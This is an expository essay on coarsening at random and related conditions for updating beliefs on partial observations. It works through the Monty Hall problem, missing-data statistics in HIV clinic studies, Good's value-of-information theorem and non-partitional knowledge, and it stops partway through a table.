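A less trivial exception arises with three possible facts. In Jaeger's version of the game show, the contestant has privately decided on door A but has not yet told the host. The host, who knows where the prize is, flips a fair coin to choose between the two doors that do not hide it. He then opens door B and shows a goat.

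The facts that he can report are "not behind A", "not behind B" and "not behind C", and exactly two of them are true wherever the prize is. Let x, y and z be the chances, under CAR, that he reports each of these facts when it is true. He always reports exactly one, so

- y + z = 1 if the prize is behind A
- x + z = 1 if it is behind B
- x + y = 1 if it is behind C

The first two equations give x = y, and the third then makes both equal to 1/2, so z is also 1/2. If all three locations are possible, CAR holds only when the host reports each true fact with probability 1/2, as he does with the fair coin. After he opens door B, doors A and C are equally likely to hide the prize, as naive conditioning implies, and the contestant gains nothing by switching.

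The answer differs from the usual 2/3 for switching because the host was free to open door A. In the ordinary game, he knows that the contestant has picked A, so he only ever reports "not behind B" or "not behind C". With only these two overlapping facts, CAR cannot hold.

Grünwald and Halpern find that the solution allows any prior probabilities. Suppose the prize is behind A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the host opens door C. The probability of A is then 0.6/0.9, or 2/3, whether one conditions on the fact or on the observation. But the solution does limit the host to opening each door with half the probability that the prize is elsewhere, so he can never open any one door more than half the time.

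With three facts, CAR can hold in only a few other arrangements. All three may be true in every possible world, or exactly one may be true in each. Or one particular fact may be true alone in some worlds and the other two true together in the rest. Any other combination violates CAR if the process makes all three reports with positive probability.

The same method works for any number of facts. It uses one unknown for each fact and one equation for each group of worlds that the facts do not distinguish. With n facts there can be up to 2ⁿ − 1 such groups, so the equations often outnumber the unknowns and have no solution. This is the main reason Grünwald and Halpern conclude that CAR holds rather rarely.

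The equations can be inconsistent even when no list contains another. Jaeger gives an example with six facts and five worlds. In one world facts 1, 2 and 3 are true, and in another facts 4, 5 and 6 are. In the remaining three worlds the true facts are 1 and 4, 2 and 5, and 3 and 6. Adding the equations for the first two worlds gives the six chances a total of 2, but adding those for the other three gives the same six chances a total of 3. Jaeger proves that comparisons of this sort, in which a world may count more than once, detect every arrangement incompatible with CAR.

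### Choosing the partition before looking

Some processes satisfy CAR because of the way they work, without any adjustment of the probabilities. Grünwald and Halpern describe a general recipe, which they call CARgen:

1. Fix a list of partitions of the worlds, and a probability for choosing each.
2. Choose one of the partitions at random, independently of which world is actual.
3. Report the cell of that partition that contains the actual world.

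Each partition can represent a sensor that can tell two worlds apart only if they are in different cells. CAR holds because, in any world w in E, the process reports E exactly when it has chosen a partition with E as a cell. The chance of this is the total probability of all such partitions, which is the same for every w in E.

The porter could meet the condition by leaving a note every morning he checks, saying either that somebody is away or that everybody is in. The coin toss then determines which of two partitions applies. One separates the mornings with an absence from those without, and the other has a single cell containing every state of the office. The absence of a note now shows only that the coin landed tails, so anyone who finds no note can stay 30% confident that neither secretary is away.

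Many problems with missing data have this form. In Grünwald and Halpern's example, adapted from work by Daniel Scharfstein, Michael Daniels and Robins, researchers measure how patients' blood pressure changes while they take a new drug, but some patients drop out. Each patient yields either an exact figure or nothing. CAR holds if the changes would have had the same distribution among the dropouts as among the patients who stayed. The researchers can then estimate the drug's effect from those who stayed. This is a substantial assumption, and Scharfstein and his colleagues discuss a real study in which physicians judged that the effect on the dropouts was very different.

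Gill, van der Laan and Robins proposed a recipe that resembles twenty questions. A questioner narrows down the possibilities with yes-or-no questions, then reports everything learned from the answers. The choice of each question and the decision to stop may depend on chance and on the earlier answers, but on nothing else about the world. The three researchers could not think of a more general way for CAR to arise in practice. Jaeger shows that this recipe and CARgen produce exactly the same processes.

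Neither recipe can produce the host who tosses a fair coin. "Not behind A" is true in two worlds, so a partition with this fact as a cell would need "behind A" as its other cell, and the host never reports that. Grünwald and Halpern therefore allow the process to discard some readings and try again. The host could look behind one of the three doors at random, open it for the contestant if he finds a goat, and pick again if he finds the prize. He then opens each of the two available doors with probability 1/2. They prove that this extended recipe, CARgen\*, can produce every process that satisfies CAR and no others, provided that the chance of discarding a reading is the same in every world. The host discards a reading with probability 1/3 wherever the prize is.

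### Jaeger's case for a stronger condition

The proviso about discarding is a weakness because it holds only if the probabilities have exactly the right values. Suppose the host tosses a coin and opens the first available door in alphabetical order on heads, and the last on tails. With a fair coin, CAR holds. But suppose the coin lands heads 80% of the time. If the prize is behind A, he opens B rather than C on heads, so he opens B with probability 80%. If the prize is behind C, he opens B rather than A only on tails, with probability 20%. When he opens B, the probability that the prize is behind A is therefore 80%, but naive conditioning still gives 50%.

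Jaeger argues that a natural process should not depend on such a coincidence. He defends a stronger condition, coarsening completely at random (CCAR), which holds when the process could have come from a random choice of partition, as in CARgen. His main theorem connects CCAR with two properties one might expect of a reasonable process. Both concern a process that makes all its random choices independently of the world and of one another, then combines them with the actual world to produce a report.

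He calls a process robust if CAR still holds after any change in the probabilities that leaves the same outcomes possible. He calls it honest if any random choices that lead it to report E in one world of E would also lead it to report E in every other world of E, ignoring choices of probability zero. The host with the coin is not honest in this sense, although he never misleads anyone. If the coin lands heads and the prize is behind A, he opens door B, which leaves A and C. With the same toss and the prize behind C, he would have opened door A, which leaves B and C.

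Jaeger proves that a set of probabilities for worlds and observations satisfies CCAR if and only if some robust process could have produced it, and also if and only if some honest process could have. The main idea of the proof is to fix the random choices of an honest process, which then assigns one report to each world. If two different reports had a world in common, an honest process would have to make both in that world, which is impossible. So the reports do not overlap, and together they cover every world. This means the random choices have selected a partition, independently of which world is actual, as CCAR requires.

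A process can satisfy CAR without being honest. In that case, for some fact E and two worlds in it, certain random choices lead to E in the first world but not the second, and others lead to E in the second but not the first. Under CAR, these two sets of choices must have the same probability. The sets do not overlap, so a small change in the probabilities can make one more likely than the other, and CAR then fails. A robust process must therefore be honest.

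Jaeger concludes that assuming CAR without CCAR means assuming that the probabilities happen to balance, which is hard to justify when little is known about the process.

Gill and Grünwald (2008), in *An Algorithmic and a Geometric Characterization of Coarsening at Random*, reply that some balances are easy to achieve. They start with a collection of sets in which every world belongs to exactly k sets. The process finds the k sets that contain the actual world and reports one of them, each with probability 1/k. A partition is the case where k is 1, and the three facts about the doors are a case where k is 2. Adding a first step that chooses at random among several such collections yields every CAR process and no others. The only requirement is a fair choice among k options, and Gill and Grünwald point out that coins and dice provide this without tuning.

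The disagreement is about which changes in the probabilities to worry about. Gill and Grünwald are right that an even chance is no coincidence if the host tosses a coin. Jaeger's argument applies if the host picks a door on a whim, because there is then no reason to expect an even chance. Jaeger also describes a process that corrupts a record by adding randomly chosen wrong values alongside the true one. The process satisfies CAR if every value is equally likely to be added, but a typist's errors would probably not be so uniform.

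Gill and Grünwald also expect CAR without CCAR to be very rare in practice. They prove that the k needed to produce every CAR process can grow exponentially with the number of worlds. Many of the processes their recipe covers are therefore too complicated to be likely in real life.

### A second test only after a positive first

CCAR allows some connections between the world and what the observer gets to see. In one of Jaeger's examples, a patient takes a medical test, and a second one only if the first is positive. Whether the second test happens therefore depends on the patient's condition, much as the cellar camera depends on the lamp.

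Jaeger gives no figures, so suppose there are 1,000 patients and we could know how each would have done on both tests. A doctor sees each patient's full record. A clerk receives only the slips with the results of the second test.

| First test | Second test | Patients | The doctor sees | The clerk sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 80 | Both results | A positive slip |
| Positive | Negative | 120 | Both results | A negative slip |
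| Negative | Would be positive | 40 | First test negative | Nothing |
| Negative | Would be negative | 760 | First test negative | Nothing |

The doctor reads that a patient's first test was negative and wonders whether the second would have been positive. Conditioning on the negative result gives the right answer, 40/800, or 5%. It would do so whatever the numbers in the table, because the doctor's three possible records ("negative", "positive then negative" and "positive then positive") never overlap. The doctor gives the second test only after a positive first result, just as the player of twenty questions asks the second question only after a yes to the first. The choice of tests therefore depends on the patient only through the first result, which is in the record.

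The clerk uses the same tests but cannot see the first result, which determines whether the second test is given. A positive slip means that the patient would test positive on the second test, which is true of 120 patients. The first test was positive for 80 of these, so naive conditioning gives a probability of 2/3 that it was positive for this patient. The right answer is 1, because only patients whose first test was positive get a slip. If no slip arrives, the probability that the second test would have been positive should fall from the overall figure of 12% to 5%, but a clerk who thinks nothing has been learned will leave it at 12%. A clerk who estimates the overall figure from the slips alone will get 80/200, or 40%.

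Conditioning on the fact alone can still give the right answer when the testing varies further. Suppose the clinic also gives the second test to a randomly chosen tenth of the patients whose first test was negative. The doctor's possible records now overlap, because "first test negative" is also true of some patients with two results. But CCAR still holds, because the clinic is choosing at random between two partitions, one that separates all four kinds of patient and one that groups together the two kinds whose first test was negative.

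The doctor gets the wrong probability if a colleague chooses which of these patients to retest by how ill they look and does not write this down. Suppose the colleague retests half of the 40 who would test positive and a tenth of the 760 who would test negative. That leaves 704 patients with only a negative first result, 20 who would test positive on a retest and 684 who would test negative. The right probability for one of them is therefore 20/704, or about 3%, but conditioning on the negative result alone gives 5%.

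Statisticians who work with incomplete data give similar advice. *Nonignorable missing data* recommends caution about ignoring the missing-data process when, for example, important variables that govern it are unavailable. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates the point with a weighing scale. If its batteries run flat, the readings are missing completely at random, meaning every reading was equally likely to be lost. A scale may also fail more often on a soft surface than on a hard one. If the analyst knows the surface and the failures are random on each type, the readings are missing at random, but not completely at random.

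By this usual definition, the second test results are not missing completely at random, because they are always missing after a negative first test and never after a positive one. But they satisfy CCAR as Jaeger defines it, because a single fixed partition describes everything the doctor can learn. Jaeger notes that missing completely at random is usually considered an unrealistically strong assumption. CCAR is weaker, and he suggests that it may hold in many practical cases where missing completely at random fails.

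### From missing data to coarse data

The condition comes from statistical work on incomplete data. In a 1973 draft, *Missing at Random*, Donald Rubin observed that most articles on missing values assumed the data were "missing at random" and ignored what had caused the gaps. He set out to define the phrase precisely and find out when ignoring the cause was justified.

The published version, Rubin (1976), *Inference and Missing Data*, gives different conditions for different kinds of inference. For Bayesian inference and inference directly from likelihoods, a statistician can ignore the process that causes missing data if two conditions hold. First, the data must be missing at random, which means that the chance of the observed pattern of gaps does not depend on the missing values. Second, the parameters of the process must be "distinct" from those being estimated. In Bayesian terms, learning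 about one set should tell the statistician nothing about the other. This would fail if, for example, a clinic lost more records during an epidemic, because the number of gaps would then be evidence of how common the disease was. For inferences based on how an estimate would vary from sample to sample, Rubin also requires the observed data to be "observed at random". He describes these as the weakest general conditions under which ignoring the process always leads to correct inferences.

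In 1977, A. P. Dawid and J. M. Dickey studied a similar problem, in which experimenters report only some of their data. They derived conditions under which a reader can ignore how the reported data were selected. A reader of selected results is in much the same position as Adam looking at the face that Eve has chosen to show.

Heitjan and Rubin (1991), in *Ignorability and Coarse Data*, extended the condition from missing values to any observation that places the true value in a set. They called such data "coarse". Coarse data include rounded figures, partly categorised ones and censored ones, such as the survival time of a patient who was still alive when the study ended. If the degree of rounding is fixed in advance, the data are grouped, which corresponds to a single partition. If it varies at random, the statistician can still treat the data as grouped, provided they are coarsened at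 random and the parameters are distinct. A later article on medical applications, *Ignorability and coarse data: some biomedical examples*, warns that treating the degree of coarseness as fixed is common and can be seriously misleading when it is random.

These statisticians usually wanted to estimate a distribution from many incomplete records, whereas Hutchison's observer has one observation and wants to know what to believe about one office or one coin. Jaeger notes that both tasks need essentially the same mathematical condition. Grünwald and Halpern systematically applied the statistical work to the puzzles about prisoners and game shows. They also showed that statisticians make a strong assumption when they treat coarse data as coarsened at random. This assumption is often hard to check from the data.

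## What an agent can learn through such a sensor

If the caretaker knows how often the cellar leaks and how often the lamp survives a leak, she can draw the right conclusion from any single picture. If she has to learn these figures from the pictures, Jaeger's warning about confusing a fact with its observation also applies, because the confusion can produce a model that does not fit the true probabilities.

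### A wrong estimate from correct pictures

Over 1,000 evenings, the caretaker can expect to collect about 50 pictures of a leak, 600 of a dry floor and 350 of darkness. She discards the dark ones because they show nothing, and divides the number of leaks by the number of pictures she can read. This gives 50/650, or about 8%, but the true rate is 20%. All 650 pictures are accurate, but a leak has a 25% chance of entering her count, while a dry floor has a 75% chance.

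More evenings make her much more confident in her estimate, but it remains less than half the true figure. After 1,000 evenings, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.6% to 9.7%. After 100,000 evenings, it runs from about 7.5% to 7.9%.

Large surveys can go wrong in the same way. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys that estimated how many Indian adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine between May and September 2021. Compared with the figures from India's vaccination portal, the survey with a median sample of 2,700 was too high by 14 percentage points on average, and the one with a median sample of 25,000 by 37 points.

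Without any assumption about the dark evenings, the caretaker's record shows only that the leak rate is between 5% and 40%. The rate would be 5% if the cellar were always dry when the picture was dark, and 40% if it were always leaking then. A longer record will not narrow this range, because about 35% of the pictures will still be dark.

On a single evening, the caretaker could avoid mistakes by including the lamp in her description of what she saw. This is not enough to estimate the leak rate. "Leak with the lamp on", "dry with the lamp on" and "lamp off" form a partition, so coarsening at random (CAR) holds, and she can learn how often each occurs. But the leak rate also depends on how often there is a leak when the lamp is off, and her pictures contain no information about that.

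### Patients who stop coming

Clinics face the same problem when they try to measure how many of their patients survive. A clinic knows a patient is alive when he comes to an appointment. If he dies at home, he stops coming, and the clinic may never learn why. A death can therefore prevent the clinic from recording it, just as a leak can short the lamp.

*Overestimates of Survival after HAART* (Bisson, Gaolathe and colleagues, 2008) reports on 410 adults who began HIV treatment at a public clinic in Botswana in 2003. According to the clinic's records, 313 were alive and in treatment, 29 had died and 68 were lost, meaning more than 30 days late for a visit. The researchers then telephoned the lost patients or their contacts and, where necessary, sent a nurse to their homes. They found that 40 of the 68 had died and 6 were still in treatment under different record numbers. They could not trace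 the other 22. Known deaths rose from 29 to 69, or from 7% of the patients to 17%.

The standard way to estimate survival is to count lost patients up to their last visit and ignore them afterwards. This works if they have the same prospects as similar patients who keep coming, which is a version of CAR. The method gave a one-year survival rate of 92% before the tracing and 83% after it. Without the tracing, the clinic would also have missed a difference between the sexes. The adjusted risk of death for men was 1.41 times that for women before the tracing, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 3.05, which easily includes no difference. After the tracing, the ratio was 1.74, with an interval of 1.05 to 2.87.

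As with the cellar, we can work out a range for the number of deaths without assuming anything about the missing cases. Before the tracing, the range was 29 to 97 deaths, or 7% to 24% of the patients. Afterwards it was 69 to 91, or 17% to 22%. The true figure is probably not at the bottom of that range, because the 22 untraced patients had started treatment with much weaker immune systems than those who stayed in care.

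### Why the record alone cannot refute the assumption

A record of reports, however long, cannot reveal that CAR was false if the number of possible worlds is finite. Gill, van der Laan and Robins (1997) prove this in *Coarsening at random* and summarise it as "CAR is everything". Whatever the frequencies of the different reports, some combination of probabilities for the worlds and a process that satisfies CAR would produce exactly the same frequencies.

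The caretaker's record, for example, fits two very different cellars:

| | The actual cellar | A cellar that satisfies CAR |
|---|---|---|
| Evenings with a leak | 1/5 | 1/13 |
| Chance of darkness if there is a leak | 75% | 35% |
| Chance of darkness if there is no leak | 25% | 35% |
| Pictures of a leak | 5% | 5% |
| Pictures of a dry floor | 60% | 60% |
| Dark pictures | 35% | 35% |

The last three rows are all that she can observe, and they are identical.

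To see why such an alternative always exists, consider a learner who treats every report as a bare fact. Let q(E) be the share of reports that say E. The learner gives the worlds whichever probabilities make the reported facts jointly most likely, which means maximising the sum of q(E) × log P(E) over all the facts. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one world to another cannot increase the sum. Adding probability to a world w increases the sum at a rate equal to the total of q(E)/P(E) over the facts E that are true in w. This total must therefore be the same for every world with positive probability, and no higher for any other world. Its average over the worlds, weighted by their probabilities, is the sum of all the q(E), which is 1. So the total is 1 in every world with positive probability.

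Suppose a process reports E with probability q(E)/P(E) in each of these worlds where E is true. The probabilities of the reports add up to 1 in each world. The process satisfies CAR, because the chance of reporting E is the same wherever E is true. Its overall frequency of reporting E is P(E) × q(E)/P(E) = q(E), the same as in the record.

For the cellar, this method gives a leak rate of 1/13 and a 35% chance of darkness in either state. A learner who ignores the observation process can therefore learn a wrong model that fits the whole record perfectly, and testing it on more pictures from the same camera will not reveal the error.

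Robins (2015) states a version of the theorem for records with missing values, assuming that every case has some chance of being complete. *On the testability of the CAR assumption* considers more general data, which need not take the form of sets of worlds. It recovers the known result that CAR is untestable for right-censored survival times.

Grünwald and Halpern point out, however, that the alternative that fits the record may give probability zero to worlds the observer considers possible. Suppose an observer has a long list of the jailer's answers in the three prisoners problem, some "b" and some "c", but never hears who went free. By the earlier proof about the jailer, these answers fit CAR only if prisoner a always goes free or never does. An observer who knows that a sometimes but not always goes free can therefore reject CAR.

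The two slogans are compatible. Gill and colleagues ask whether the reports alone can rule out CAR, while Grünwald and Halpern ask whether CAR can hold without ruling out worlds that the observer thinks possible. The qualification does not help the caretaker, because the alternative in the table allows for both a leak and a dry floor. She can reject that alternative only if she knows something her pictures don't show, such as that water shorts lamps.

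### Information from outside the record

Knowing how the lamp behaves would let the caretaker correct her estimate. If an electrician tells her that the lamp stays on 25% of the time when there is a leak and 75% of the time when there is not, she can divide each count by the chance of recording a case of that kind. The 50 leaks become 200 and the 600 dry floors become 800, which gives the true leak rate of 1/5.

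She needs only the ratio of these two chances. If a dry floor is three times as likely to be visible as a leak, each recorded leak should count three times. The weighted counts are then 150 leaks to 600 dry floors, which again gives a leak rate of 1/5. If she can only guess the ratio, she can check how much the leak rate depends on it. A ratio of 1 gives 8%, 2 gives 14%, and 5 gives 29%. Grünwald and Halpern mention a more formal method by Robins, Andrea Rotnitzky and Daniel Scharfstein, in which the statistician assigns a prior distribution to a number that measures how far the process departs from CAR.

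A second sensor can replace the guess with a measurement. A moisture probe that works in the dark would find a leak on about 43% of the dark evenings and 8% of the others, and that difference would show that CAR is false. The probe could fail on most evenings and still show this, as long as its failures were unrelated to leaks. A second camera that relied on the same lamp would add nothing.

Researchers in Brazil had a second sensor of this kind for HIV in pregnant women. Clinics offered the women a routine test, and a separate surveillance programme tested even those who refused it. *Transitioning from antenatal surveillance surveys to routine HIV testing* gives the results for 2010 to 2012. Among the women who refused, 0.59% had HIV, compared with 0.33% of those who accepted, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly. The figure for all the women was 0.37%, so the routine tests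 alone would have understated it by about a tenth. The error was small partly because only about 15% of the women refused.

Giving more weight to participants who resemble the people who refused, for example in age and sex, fails to correct for refusals if HIV status itself affects the decision. *HIV status and participation in HIV surveillance*, a study from South Africa, explains that people who suspect they are infected may refuse because they are afraid of having it confirmed. Two people can then be alike in every respect the survey records and still differ in both their HIV status and their willingness to be tested. The study therefore links the survey to the records of an HIV treatment programme.

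If there is no second sensor, someone can check the missing cases in person. A random sample is enough, so the caretaker could take a torch to the cellar on some of the dark evenings, chosen at random. If she goes down only when she hears dripping, she will overestimate how often the cellar leaks on dark evenings.

Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues (2018), in *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment among active patients*, used such a sample to measure deaths among 165,464 HIV patients in Zambia. The clinics had recorded deaths for 1% of the patients and lost contact with another 17%. The researchers selected 2,892 of the 28,111 lost patients, and health workers tried at least three times to find each one by searching records, telephoning and travelling to look for them. They learned whether 2,163 of these patients were alive or dead, and the researchers estimated that 17% of all the lost patients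 had died. Giving each traced patient extra weight to represent others who were lost raised the estimated two-year death rate from 1.9% to 7.0%.

The same problem remains on a smaller scale, because the health workers could not find out what had happened to a quarter of the sample. Ignoring the survey weights, the share of the sample that had died would be 13% if all of these patients were alive and 38% if all of them were dead. So 7.0% is much better than 1.9%, but it still depends on an assumption about the patients who were not found.

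The caretaker can also change the context by fitting a lamp that water cannot short. Suppose the new lamp still fails on 35% of evenings, but for reasons unconnected with leaks. In 1,000 evenings she will again get about 650 readable pictures, but now 130 of them, or 1/5, will show a leak. Even a lamp that worked on only a tenth of evenings would eventually give her the right figure, as long as leaks did not affect whether it worked.

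### What free information is worth

To find out what the camera is worth to the caretaker, we need to give her a decision to make. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who uses it properly, and raises it unless one act would be best whatever the information turned out to be. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* paraphrases the theorem as "look before you leap if looking is free".

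*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) describes several forerunners of Good's argument, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson. Good wanted to explain why people should base their probabilities on all their evidence. Critics might object that he had only justified collecting new evidence. He answered that consulting an existing record is also an observation, and worth making if it is free.

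Suppose a plumber costs 1 and fixes any leak, while an untreated leak costs 4. Calling the plumber is then worthwhile whenever the probability of a leak is above 1/4. The table shows the caretaker's total losses over 100 evenings.

| Picture | Evenings | Loss if she calls the plumber | Loss if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leak | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| A dry floor | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Darkness | 35 | 35 | 60 |
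| All evenings | 100 | 100 | 80 |

Without the camera, she has to do the same thing every evening. Her best choice is never to call, which gives a loss of 80, or 0.80 an evening. With the camera, she can choose the action with the smaller loss in each row. She calls the plumber when she sees a leak or darkness, and her loss is 5 + 0 + 35 = 40, or 0.40 an evening. The camera is therefore worth 0.40 an evening to her.

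Another caretaker treats darkness as uninformative. She leaves the probability of a leak at 20% when the picture is dark, so she does not call the plumber. Her loss is 5 + 0 + 60 = 65, or 0.65 an evening, and the same camera is worth only 0.15 to her. She does no better than someone who never sees the picture but receives an alert when the camera shows a leak. When the picture is dark, the two caretakers act differently if an untreated leak costs between 7/3 and 5. Below that range neither calls the plumber, and above it both do.

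The table also contains the idea of Good's proof. Choosing the smaller loss in every row can never give a larger total than keeping to one column. In terms of utility, let g(k, a) be the probability of result k multiplied by the expected utility of act a given that result. Then

Σₖ maxₐ g(k, a) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ g(k, a)

The left side is the expected utility of looking first, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing now. The guarantee holds only on average, and on 20 of the 35 dark evenings the careful caretaker still pays a plumber to visit a dry cellar.

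The theorem depends on several assumptions. Looking must use up nothing of value, including time and other opportunities. The possible results must form a partition, so that the observer learns exactly one of them. Looking must also leave the state of the world and the available acts unchanged. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates this last assumption with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and tells Abbott that he lit it to check.

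Good's proof also assumes Leonard Savage's decision theory, in which the probabilities of the states do not depend on the act. Skyrms points out that the theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which values an act partly for what it indicates about the world. In Newcomb's problem, someone can take an opaque box, or take both that box and $1,000 in plain sight. An experimenter has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she predicted that the person would take that box alone, and her predictions are usually right. An evidential decision theorist would refuse a free look inside the box, because he knows that he would take both after looking, whatever he saw, and that taking both would be evidence that the box was empty.

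Finally, the agent must be certain that it will condition on the result of the observation and then choose the best act. Naive conditioning breaks this assumption, and free information can then do harm. Suppose the caretaker receives only alerts and has to decide whether to call an electrician. Calling costs 1 and leaving a broken lamp unrepaired costs 2, so she should call if the lamp is more likely to be off than on. Before any alert, the probability that it is off is 35%, so she does not call, and her expected loss is 0.70. But if she conditions on the leak when she gets an alert, she becomes 75% confident that the lamp is off and calls. She does this on 5 evenings in 100, and the lamp is on every time. On the other evenings she treats silence as no news and does not call. Her expected loss rises to 0.75, so she would be better off without the alerts, just as Hutchison's bettor would be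 better off ignoring the green light.

Skyrms gives a more general condition that explains this result. The theorem holds for any change of belief that the agent regards in advance as learning. This means that the agent's present probability for a proposition, given that their later probability for it will be x, is x. The naive caretaker's beliefs about the lamp do not meet this condition, because the probability that it is off is zero given that an alert will make her 75% confident that it is off.

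### Lighting the cellar before looking

A lamp that always worked would let the caretaker see every leak. She would call the plumber on 20 evenings in 100, so her loss would fall to 0.20 an evening. That is 0.20 less than she loses with the present lamp if she reads darkness correctly, and 0.45 less if she ignores it.

The lamp that fails at random on 35% of evenings gives the right estimate of the leak rate but is slightly less useful for deciding whether to call the plumber. Darkness now leaves the probability of a leak at 20%, so she does not call him on dark evenings. Over 100 evenings, she pays for 13 visits and suffers 7 untreated leaks, a loss of 13 + 28 = 41, or 0.41 an evening. Her loss with the old lamp was 0.40, because darkness was then evidence of a leak.

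Suppose now that she keeps the old lamp but can also switch on a waterproof lantern, at a cost of 0.10 an evening. If the camera takes only one picture each evening, the order of her actions matters:

- If she switches on the lantern and then takes the picture, she sees every leak, and her loss is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30.
- If she takes the picture and then switches on the lantern, the light comes too late to help, and her loss is 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50.

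The lantern is valuable only because of the picture that follows. By itself it neither repairs the leak nor gives her any information, so a planning program that scored each action only by its immediate benefit would never choose it.

If pictures are free, she can save money by taking one first, then lighting the lantern and taking another only if the first is dark. Her expected loss is 0.20 + 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.235. After a dark picture, lighting the lantern and looking again is better than calling the plumber at once if the lantern costs less than 4/7, since there is a 4/7 chance that it will save her an unnecessary visit.

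Other actions spoil the context, so the agent should look before taking them. For example, the factory robot described by Draper and colleagues inspects a part before painting it.

An action that improves the context can also change the fact the agent wants to observe. The caretaker could protect the old lamp by turning off the water supply to the house. If the leak came from a pipe, the camera would then give her a clear picture of a cellar that had stopped leaking.

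## When the observer cannot tell what has been observed

The advice to condition on E* assumes that anyone who observes E notices that they have observed it, and that anyone who observes nothing notices that too. The caretaker gets no alert on 95 evenings out of 100, and she should condition on that silence. But she can't do so if she has fallen asleep, because she won't notice that no alert came.

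Both assumptions can fail. Suppose a guest at a party drinks some punch, which is equally likely to be strong or alcohol-free. If he is sober an hour later, he can tell that he is, but if he is drunk, he learns nothing about his condition and cannot notice that he has learned nothing.

If the guest conditions on the facts he learns, his probability of being sober rises to 1 when he is sober and stays at 1/2 when he is drunk. So before he drinks, he can predict that this probability will rise from 0.5 to an average of 0.75 (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2), although he has no reason to be more than 50% confident now.

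Conditioning on "I have learned nothing" would remove the error. Only a drunk guest learns nothing, so his probability of being sober would fall to 0 and the average would return to 0.5. But the drunk guest would have to reason from a fact about his own mind that he has not noticed. Dreamers have the same problem. People who are awake can usually tell that they are, but dreamers seldom notice that they lack evidence of being awake.

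### Observing that one observes

We can make the assumption precise using the agent's information set, which is the set of worlds it still considers possible after looking. This set may differ from one world to another. The agent observes X, written Obs(X), if X is true in every world in the set. Obs(X) is itself true in some worlds and false in others, so the agent can observe, or fail to observe, that it has observed X.

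Abram Demski, who studies the theory of rational agents, uses this model to argue that agents in the physical world often observe something without observing that they have observed it. Say that w₁ leads to w₂ if an agent in w₁ would consider w₂ possible. The relation is transitive if, whenever w₁ leads to w₂ and w₂ leads to w₃, w₁ also leads to w₃. Demski's argument relies on the fact that Obs(X) implies Obs(Obs(X)) for every X if and only if the relation is transitive.

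Suppose that the relation is transitive and that an agent in w₁ observes X. Then X is true in every world in its information set in w₁. Let w₂ be any world in that set. By transitivity, every world the agent would consider possible in w₂ is also in the set, so it would observe X in w₂ too. This holds for every w₂ in the set, so the agent in w₁ observes that it observes X.

Suppose that w₁ leads to w₂ and w₂ leads to w₃, but w₁ does not lead to w₃. Let X be the proposition that is true everywhere except in w₃. The agent observes X in w₁, because it has ruled out w₃, but it would not observe X in w₂. In w₁ it cannot rule out being in w₂, so it does not observe that it observes X.

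Small measurement errors make the relation intransitive. Suppose an observer can judge the position of a coffee cup to within 1 mm. The cup is 100 mm from the edge of the table, so she considers every position from 99 to 101 mm possible, and she observes that the cup is at most 101 mm from the edge. But for all she knows, the cup is at 101 mm, in which case she would consider 102 mm possible and would not observe "at most 101 mm". She therefore does not observe that she has observed it. To make the relation transitive, she would have to consider 102 mm possible from the start, then 103 mm, and so on until she considered every position possible. Demski concludes that an agent cannot always update on Obs(X), even though it would do better if it could.

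The philosopher Timothy Williamson had made a similar point about a clock face with no marks and a pointer that moves in steps too small to see. Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, reduces the argument to three claims that cannot all be true:

1. The most an observer learns from a brief glance is that the pointer lies in some interval from a to b.
2. Her evidence includes the fact that, if the pointer is exactly at b, the glance does not show that it is no further than b.
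3. Whenever she has something as evidence, she also has it as evidence that she does.

She has learned that the pointer is no further than b (claim 1), and she has learned that she has learned this (claim 3). She can then infer from claim 2 that the pointer is not exactly at b, which is more than claim 1 allows. Williamson gives up claim 3. Robert Stalnaker and Salow, in *The Externalist’s Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, keep claim 3 and reject claim 2, which means denying that the observer has this evidence about the limits of her own eyesight.

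Another reply is that a measurement can be imprecise without making the relation intransitive. A camera that rounds the cup's position down to a whole millimetre gives the same reading, 100, for every position from 100 mm up to but not including 101 mm, so its readings partition the possible positions. If the camera also makes random errors, the observer can condition on the reading, as the robot with the noisy position sensor did. So Demski's argument works only if the observer is unsure of the reading as well as the cup's position.

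This is plausible in a brain, because the nerves that carry a signal add noise. A defender of E* can answer that the signal must at some point reach whatever does the updating, and that E* should describe what arrives there. This answer works well for a computer program that receives one of a fixed list of messages. It is less clear that a person has such a point, or could describe what arrives at it.

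The drunk guest's problem is different because his relation is transitive. When sober, he considers only "sober" possible, so he observes that he is sober and observes that he observes it. When drunk, he considers both states possible and fails to notice that he has not observed which one he is in. Gallow points out that, if evidence is always true, agents who notice everything they have failed to learn also notice everything they have learned. Noticing failures to learn is therefore the more demanding requirement, and an agent meets it in every world only if its information sets form a partition.

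### Information that does not form a partition

Good's theorem about the value of free information assumes a partition. In 1989 the economist John Geanakoplos showed how far one can relax this. He considered agents who condition on their information set in each world and then choose the act that seems best. Such an agent never expects to lose by using free information, whatever its prior and whatever the decision, if three conditions hold:

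- The information set always includes the actual world.
- The relation between worlds is transitive.
- Any two information sets either have no world in common, or one contains the other.

If any of the conditions fails, there is some prior and some decision for which the agent would do better without the information.

The guest at the party meets all three. His information set contains one state when he is sober and both states when he is drunk. Suppose he has to choose how to get home. If he is drunk, he makes the choice he would have made with no information, and if he is sober, he makes the best choice for a sober person. In either state, he does at least as well as he would have without the information. So although his confidence in being sober is too high on average, he does not expect to lose by acting on it.

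The third condition fails in the following example. Suppose the pressure in a boiler is equally likely to be low, normal or high. An operator who glances at the gauge always recognises normal pressure. When the pressure is low, she can rule out only "high", and when it is high, she can rule out only "low". She doesn't notice that she is unsure. If she did, she could infer that the pressure is not normal.

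| Actual pressure | What she considers possible | Her probability of normal pressure |
|---|---|---|
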